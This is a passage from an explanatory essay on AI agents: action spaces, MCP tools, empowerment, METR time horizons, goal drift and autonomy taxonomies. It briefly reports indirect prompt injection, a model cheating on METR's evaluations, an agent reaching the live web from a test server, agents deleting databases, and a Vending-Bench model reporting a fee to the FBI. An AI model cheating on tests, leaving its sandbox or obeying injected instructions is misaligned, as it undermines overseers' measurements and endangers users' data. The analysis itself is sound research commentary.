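But the dispute is partly about the word "agent". Butlin and Dung don't claim that today's AI systems build or repair themselves, and Barandiaran and Almendros don't deny that these systems can complete complex tasks. They could agree on every fact about version D and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Butlin sets the 2009 definition aside as focused on biology, and Barandiaran and Almendros usually specify that language models lack *autonomous* agency.

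The choice of definition still matters because the definitions answer different questions. A shop that wants to know whether version D will make a series of lookups to reach a refund needs to know about its planning and tools, not whether it maintains itself. Self-maintenance is more relevant to whether anything can be good or bad for version D itself. Things are good or bad for a bacterium depending on whether they help keep it alive. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model has nothing comparable, and Butlin's evidence that a program can learn to pursue rewards doesn't show that the program is better off for getting them.

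## How much depends on what a system can reach and change?

Version D of the refund assistant can pay customers only because the shop gave it a payment tool. Without that tool, the same model with the same instructions could still investigate the broken mugs and recommend a $12 refund, but an employee would have to pay it. If the shop instead gave the model a terminal on its main server, the model might be able to change every customer's records.

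In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) argues that an agent's model and memory determine how complex a goal it can pursue, its settings determine how much it does without asking, and its tools determine its action space, the set of actions open to it. Login details also affect what an agent can reach. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, but it could also do so with a general web browser and the user's password.

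### Chess, a sandbox and the web

Russell and Norvig classify environments by properties that affect how hard it is to act in them:

- An environment is fully observable if the agent can sense everything relevant to its choice.
- It is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action settle what happens next.
- It is episodic if each decision stands alone, and sequential if decisions affect later ones. Labelling messages in version C is episodic, because one customer's label has no effect on the next customer's.
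- It is static if nothing changes while the agent is deciding, and dynamic otherwise.
- It may contain one agent or several.

The table shows these properties for a chess program, a coding agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer with no internet connection), and an agent browsing the open web.

| Property | Chess program | Code sandbox | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable? | Yes | Nearly, since the agent can open any file | No |
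| Deterministic? | Yes, apart from the opponent's moves | Mostly | No, since pages fail to load and prices change |
| Episodic or sequential? | Sequential | Sequential, until someone resets it | Sequential |
| Static or dynamic? | Static, unless there is a clock | Mostly static | Dynamic |
| Other agents? | One opponent | None | Millions of people and programs |

*Environment types*, a lecture slide that applies the scheme to chess and taxi driving, lists chess with a clock as "semi" static, because the board stays the same while the player thinks but the clock keeps running. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of the textbook, adds a distinction between known and unknown environments. Solitaire is known but only partly observable, because the player knows the rules but can't see every card. A new computer game may be fully observable but unknown, if the player can see the whole map but hasn't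 been told what the buttons do.

These properties help explain why a model that does well in a sandbox may do badly on the web, but they don't measure how much damage it could do. A transfer to the wrong account would be a serious mistake even in a payment system that was fully observable, deterministic and free of other agents.

### Actions inside and outside the system

A language-model agent can also act on itself. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) divides an agent's actions into external actions, which affect or query the outside world, and internal actions, which use the agent's own memory. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, reasoning, which produces new text in short-term working memory, and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

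Systems differ greatly in how they divide their actions between external and internal ones. SayCan, a robot control system from 2022, had 551 external skills, such as "find the apple", and no internal actions. Tree of Thoughts, a method for solving puzzles, explores and compares many lines of reasoning, but its only external action is to submit an answer.

Internal actions need limits too. Sumers and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that should be able to read and write its record of past conversations, but only read the list of items for sale and its own code. They consider it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its code than to let it store experiences, because the agent could introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions. But stored experiences can also cause errors. If version D had a long-term memory and wrongly noted that the shop refunds whole orders when one item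 breaks, it might overpay the next hundred customers.

It is sometimes unclear whether an action is internal or external. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding by who controls the thing acted on. The live Wikipedia is external because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as memory. Running code on the agent's own virtual machine is a form of reasoning, while running it on an outside machine is an external action. The same command to delete a folder may therefore be internal or external, depending on where it runs.

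Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, split the action space into tool calls, messages to people or other agents, and text. They report that a global bank counts a system as agentic only if it invokes other systems and changes their state, which excludes chat assistants. In their formal model, only tool calls change the environment. This is too simple, because a message can change the bank's records indirectly by persuading a manager to approve a loan.

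### Access in deployment

For someone deploying an agent, the most basic distinction is between reading and writing. Four of version D's tools only read, and the fifth pays out money. Stein cites cases of agents in commercial use deleting live databases. Read access isn't always safe either, and Stein also cites cases of such agents exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records.

Read access also exposes an agent to other people's instructions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. An agent that can only read and reason may then give its user a false answer, but one that can also send e-mail could forward the user's files to the attacker. The risk therefore depends on the combination of tools, and a developer who approves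 each tool separately can miss it.

Some changes are easier to undo than others. A programmer can usually restore an edited file from an earlier version, but a sender can't take back an e-mail once the recipient has read it. Whether a change can be undone depends on the surroundings as well as the tool. Deleting a database, for example, is much less harmful if there is a recent backup. Timing can matter too, since a shop may be able to correct a wrong delivery address only until the van leaves.

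A sandbox makes most mistakes reversible if it is fully sealed. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models tasks on copies of several websites. In 40% of its runs on the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit. The researchers had meant it to work on the test server, but its browser could reach the live web.

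Finally, a system may act directly or only through a person. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees. An employee can easily check a request to pay $12 to a named customer, but will find it harder to judge a request to click on part of a web page, and an agent that controls a browser may make hundreds of such requests. Stein expects these reviews to become arduous as general-purpose tools spread.

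### Tools that arrive after the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is a standard way of connecting tools to AI agents. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools in a common format. Any scaffold that supports the protocol can then use them, so a user can, for example, add browser control to Claude Code with a single command. Adding a tool changes the action space of the same model, possibly in ways that nobody tested before the model was released.

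Independent developers can also release tools well before official ones appear. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model sort them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the system. Human experts agreed with the model's grouping 81% of the time. Stein also separated tools for a constrained environment, such as one company's data service, from general-purpose tools that can control a browser or a whole computer.

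| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The two trends in downloads are connected, since the tools with the widest reach are mostly ones that can also change things. Tools that could act made up 94% of general-purpose downloads, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments.

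The download figures are less reliable than the count of tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it, an installation adds nine uses to the action group even if the agent only ever reads. Ready-made connectors in chatbots are mostly missing from the data, and programmers' tools are probably overrepresented. The shift towards action is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but the 65% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' tool calls that change something.

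Stein also estimated the stakes, using a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools matched occupations with medium stakes, such as computer administration, but finance had unusually many tools for high-stakes work. These ratings describe the occupation, not the tool's action. Tools for medical work, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Stein did not classify actions by reversibility and duration, but suggests that future studies do so.

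Companies can also use the protocol to narrow an agent's access. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that because the calls pass through a common connection, a company can keep a list of permitted tools there and log what the agent does. Such a list works better for a tool with one purpose than for a browser, which can do whatever the websites it reaches allow.

### Counting outcomes in bits

The browser also shows why a count of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a different measure, called empowerment, which depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the mathematics. They treat the environment as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and its later observations coming out at the other.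 Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that could get through:

```
empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)
I(A; S)     = H(S) - H(S | A)
```

A is the action and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I(A; S), is the information the action gives about S. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

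Suppose an assistant can set an order's status to "open", "paid", "refused" or "escalated", and can see the status afterwards. If it chooses each with probability ¼, the uncertainty about the result is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the action gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits of information about the result. No other set of probabilities gives more, so the assistant's empowerment is 2 bits. When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A fifth tool that also sets the status to "paid" would not increase it, because it adds no new outcome.

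Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. With two possible statuses and a tool that sets the wrong one 10% of the time, the assistant's empowerment over the status is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the assistant has read-only access, it can't change the status, so its empowerment is 0.

An agent's empowerment can vary with its location. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay still, which gives it 25 possible sequences of two actions. In an open area, these sequences lead to 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. At the end of a corridor, they lead to only three squares, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits.

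Read-only access scores zero here because we are measuring the order's status. The original definition uses the agent's observations instead, so an assistant that can open any of four different files has 2 bits, because its choice determines what it sees next. That definition can also miss real effects. As *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out, influence counts only if the agent can observe it. If an assistant sends confidential files to a stranger and never sees any result, that effect is not counted. Anyone interested in risk should therefore measure external state, and has to decide which parts of the world to include.

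### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song and colleagues defined a version of empowerment over the state of the environment and trained a program to estimate it from records of what language models did. They used the actions a model took instead of the best possible ones, so their score reflects the model's skill as well as its access.

In one experiment, GPT-4o started logged out of a shop's administration website and had to find a username and password on a hidden page. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.) When usernames and passwords were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for passwords, possibly because a correct username is useless without the right password. Nobody had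 told the program that logging in was important, so Song and colleagues suggest that such scores could help detect an agent gaining access it shouldn't have.

They also propose empowerment as a measure of general ability, but the evidence for this is mixed. On three of the four kinds of website they tested, models with higher empowerment also did better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping tasks, which required reasoning about prices, showed no such relationship, and the correlation across all the websites together was only 0.39. Qwen's visits to the real web raised its empowerment score while it was failing its tasks. In a test of customer service for a retailer, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages.

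### A log entry and a million dollars

A more basic problem with empowerment as a measure of risk is that it ignores how much harm each outcome would do. A system that can choose whether to write one line in a log file has two possible outcomes and scores 1 bit, the same as a system that can choose whether to wire a million dollars. If the first system can write or omit each of twenty lines, it has 2²⁰ possible outcomes and scores 20 bits, although it still can't do much harm.

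Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result about assistants that try to give people more power. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with endless irrelevant options to one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. They compare empowerment with a measure based on goals:

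```
power = log2 of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of success)^ζ
```

The chance of success is the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they pursued it. The number ζ is at least 1, and higher values give more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably.

Suppose one interface offers 1,000 wallpapers to someone who doesn't care about wallpaper, and another lets them pay a bill or cancel it, both of which they might want to do. Empowerment is about 10 bits for the wallpapers and 1 bit for the bill. The goal-based measure also gives the bill log₂(1 + 1) = 1, but it gives the wallpapers log₂ 0, or minus infinity, because they help with none of the person's goals. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

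Their measure concerns what people can achieve, but one could adapt it to the risk from an agent by replacing the list of goals with a list of harms, each weighted by its severity. Someone would then have to write the list and set the weights, which empowerment was designed to avoid. OpenAI's advice to rate each tool by reversibility and financial impact roughly does this, and would rate the wire transfer as much riskier than the twenty log lines.

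## How long must a system pursue a goal, and who sets the goal?

Few definitions of an agent set a minimum duration. Franklin and Graesser ask only that an agent act over time, and Staufer and colleagues asked for at least three tool calls. Companies nevertheless advertise "long-horizon" and "long-running" agents, and these words can refer to any of five properties:

- Task length is how long the work would take a skilled person.
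- Running time is how long the system works, by the clock, before it stops.
- Goal persistence is holding to a goal despite interruptions, distractions and pressure to do something else.
- Some systems have no fixed finishing point. "Fix the invoice tests" has one, but "keep the invoices in order" doesn't.
- A system might also set its own goals, at least in part.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs all winter with no finishing point, but a person could do any part of its job in a moment. A coding agent might finish four hours of a programmer's work in twenty minutes, then do nothing until the next request.

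### Task length in human time

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, usually called a time horizon or task horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

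METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
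2. The model attempts each task six times, in a scaffold that gives it tools and limits its tokens and time. Software scores most of the results, and people check for runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as:

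```
P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

P is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. At 80% success, its horizon was only 27 minutes. The two figures determine b:

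```
At 80% success:       (27/289)^b = 0.25
Therefore:            b = ln 0.25 / ln(27/289) ≈ 0.58
For an 8-hour task:   P = 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.58) ≈ 0.43
```

The model would therefore complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks, even though its horizon is under five hours. With b at 0.58, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.5. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

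A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The simple curve doesn't fit the data perfectly. Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success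 rate can change the horizon a lot.

The human timings are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

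### Where the measurements stand

METR (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the models reliably. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR needs tasks that a model fails to see where its success rate drops. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

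Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. R&D World reports that the estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

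In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

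Real work may be harder than METR's tasks of the same length. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to what an employee who knows the project could do. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

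With the October figures, the same formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, using the middle of each range. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates nine minutes for Google and calculates that extrapolations from METR's data overstate OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33.

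Part of this gap comes from which people were timed. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If that applied fully here, the remaining gap would be about threefold. The mix of tasks can also change, since researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

### Capability and persistence

METR's horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and none of these figures measures how long a model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may never have run for more than two hours.

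The horizon is also a weak measure of how firmly a model holds to a goal. A model that forgot what it was doing would fail a long debugging task, so success requires some persistence. But METR states each task's goal clearly, and the tasks don't involve other agents with different goals. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of the tasks are "punishing" and argues that they are too unrealistic to support predictions about real work. Even a reader who rejects that conclusion can accept that the tasks weren't designed to distract a model from its goal.

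METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but a researcher studying persistence would also want to know whether an agent working through them alone starts to skip steps or forget the required format around, say, problem 600.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike and colleagues (2025) tested persistence more directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They define goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline, either when the environment presents competing goals or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its main one. The baseline matters because an agent can also fail through lack of skill, without any change of goal.

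Each agent received its goal in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the rest of the input, and then faced pressure to pursue something else. Suppose a trading agent has to reduce the emissions of the companies it invests in, but must first raise money by maximising profit. If it keeps maximising profit once it has the money, it has started to treat a means as its main goal.

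All the agents tested drifted somewhat from their goals, and they drifted more when the work required them to adapt over a long period under pressure. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an additional scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Arike and colleagues found evidence linking drift to pattern-matching, which agents became more prone to as their input grew longer. After two hundred profitable trades, the model's input contains many examples of trading for profit, and another such trade would continue the pattern. The instruction to reduce emissions, by contrast, may appear only once, at the beginning.

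*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. The researchers told more recent agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and the agents mostly kept to the goal even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. This could matter for a company that starts a job with a cheap model and then, when the job gets difficult, hands it to a better model along with the record.

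An agent with a harmful goal would be more dangerous if it drifted from that goal less. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk of sustained deception.

An agent can also be right to abandon a goal. Lee observes that goals often evolve while people work on a project. If the customer with the broken mugs writes again to ask for new mugs instead, the refund assistant should stop arranging her refund, but it should carry on if a web page contains an instruction to stop. A test of persistence therefore has to specify who is allowed to change the goal. Otherwise, an agent that resisted every change would get a misleadingly high score.

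Long-running business simulations test whether an agent can stay organised when nobody is trying to divert it from its goal. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each job was easy, but a full run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it lost track of an order or misread a delivery date. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

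The failures showed no clear connection with when the model's input became full, which suggests that running out of memory didn't cause them. They also don't look much like the drift in the trading experiments. The model that wrote to the FBI was still trying to protect the business's money, but it was wrong about whether the business existed. The models were from early 2025, so the failure rates don't describe current ones.

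### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of "turns" in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the system starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

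The growth was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the system with more ambitious tasks. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

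Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly by comparing its longest turns with Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and much of the gap arises because turns are measured in the agent's time and the horizon in human working time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers three and a half hours of human work. The conclusion is more convincing for the median turn, which would cover less than four minutes of human work at the same speed, although many turns that short are probably small requests that need no more.

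Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy because a slow system scores higher than a fast one. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. Better models and splitting work among subagents can both shorten turns.

Totals across several agents are even easier to misread, because they don't show how long any single agent worked. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the work done by agents at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day. Agents can do more than 45 hours of work per researcher in 24 hours only because researchers run several at once. By mid-October, over two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four.

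### Open-ended goals

A short request can leave most of the goal unspecified. If a shop owner tells an agent to "make the website better", the agent has to decide whether that means faster pages, clearer text or more sales. It can also ask the owner, who then supplies part of the goal while the work is under way. When Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

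An instruction can be clear but have no end point. Anthropic used Claude to rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million tool calls on scales from 1 to 10, and some of the highest autonomy scores went to routine monitoring. Regular "heartbeat checks" on whether a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and watching e-mail for urgent business messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Nobody directs these agents from one check to the next, but a person decided what they should watch for. Each check may be very short, so an agent could run for a year without being able to complete a one-hour task.

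Agents do set their own subgoals, as version D of the refund assistant did when it decided to check the customer's address.

*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues, describes a language model agent that chose its own tasks in the video game Minecraft. It repeatedly proposed its next task based on what it had and what it could already do. For example, it might decide to make a better pickaxe and then look for iron. But the researchers had instructed it in the prompt to discover as many different things as possible, so the tasks it chose served a goal that people had written.

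Proposing a task is also easier than proposing a good one. METR's staff rejected the evaluations that models designed for them. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions. The researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones, and another doubted that people would keep their advantage.

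There seems to be no documented case of a deployed system that sets its own final goals, meaning goals it pursues for their own sake. In the examples above, a user, a developer or a researcher supplied the goal that the subgoals served. Training can also give a system goals that nobody stated, as with a recommender that learns to change people's tastes, but the system doesn't choose those goals either.

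It is hard to say what choosing a final goal would involve. Suppose a developer told an agent to pick any goal it liked and pursue it for a year. If it picked the goal it expected to be most useful to people, its more basic goal would be usefulness to people, which it would have got from its training or instructions. If it picked at random, the goal wouldn't come from either source, but few people would say the agent had set its own goal. Humans have a similar problem, since nobody chooses all their basic desires. Franklin and Graesser's definition allows an agent's agenda to come from evolution or a designer, so under that definition this agent has its own agenda however it picks the goal.

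## How do the published taxonomies of AI agents compare?

Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying agents by properties such as autonomy, planning and access to tools. Some grade autonomy alone, some score several dimensions separately, and others sort systems by their parts. The same system can be classified very differently under different schemes. For example, Version C of the refund assistant, the fixed pipeline, is near the top of one autonomy scale and near the bottom of another.

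### Older scales of automation

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents were sold. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the scale's best-known version, the person does everything at level 1. The computer acts only with the person's approval at level 5, allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, and acts and then reports to the person at level 7. At level 10 it ignores the person. Parasuraman and colleagues later graded different functions separately, because a system can gather information automatically while leaving the decision to a person.

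The SAE driving levels also depend on who has to step in when something goes wrong. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take control. A level 4 car must handle problems without a person's help within the conditions it was built for. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) applies similar levels to agents in general, so that a level 3 agent decides for itself when to hand control back. But AI agents do many different tasks, while cars all do the same one, so an agent's level means little unless the task is specified.

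### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. In its running example, a user asks an agent with a web browser and other tools to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | Systems placed there in June 2025 |
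|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and asks for help with single steps, such as summarising a report | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which areas to explore; the user can request changes but may not be able to take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
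| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or before a consequential step | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its log and press an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out intentions, and which depends partly on tools. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy than one that has only a calculator and runs all day unsupervised.

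The claim is more convincing about adding questions than about removing them. A developer can always make a capable agent ask more often, but an agent that needs the answers will mostly fail if it can't ask.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that completes 85% of an easy set alone is at level 5. On a harder set, the same agent completes 60% alone and doesn't pass until a user gives advice, when it completes 82%, which puts it at level 3. Its design is the same in both cases, so the test partly measures how capable it is.

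Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the refund assistant's case is the customer. If the shop requires an employee to approve every payment, the customer's role stays the same, although the system has much less freedom. The user can also be another AI system, so a level 3 agent could consult its user all day without involving a person.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Adding a tool would require renewing the certificate. This requirement would be hard to enforce for a product like Claude Code, whose users can add tools themselves.

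The *TrustX* framework uses the five levels and requires stricter controls at each higher level. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that a higher level does not always mean much more risk. A level 4 agent that can earn money for itself as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does so without approval.

### Control over the program

Mitchell and colleagues grade how far the model, and not the developer's code, controls what the program does:

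1. The model's output has no effect on the program's flow.
2. The model chooses between branches.
3. The model chooses a tool and the inputs to it.
4. The model controls whether the loop continues.
5. The model writes and runs new code. They call this a fully autonomous agent, and they argue that nobody should develop one.

Version C of the refund assistant is at the second of these steps, because the model only picks a branch. On the scale of user roles it is at or near level 5, because the customer sends one message and the program pays without involving her again. Both scales measure a transfer of control, but Mitchell and colleagues mostly track control passing from the developer's code to the model, while Feng and colleagues track control passing from the user to the whole system. Mitchell and colleagues say that a higher level means both less user input and less developer code, but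 in version C the customer gives little input even though the developer wrote nearly all the code.

Mitchell and colleagues' top level is also ambiguous. Claude Code writes and runs code, which counts as full autonomy in their table of levels, even if the programmer has to approve every command. But elsewhere they specify that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", and an approval step is arguably such a constraint.

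### Scoring autonomy by reading code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score autonomy without running the system. They looked for particular settings in the code of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. One setting determines whether an agent consults a person always, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another determines whether the code an agent runs is kept inside a container, which isolates that code from the rest of the computer.

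Cihon and colleagues rated autonomy as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes. The two impact attributes are the actions the system can take and the environment in which it can take them. The three oversight attributes are how the agents' interactions are organised, how a person is involved, and how visible the system's activity is. Three researchers scored ten applications and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

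| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
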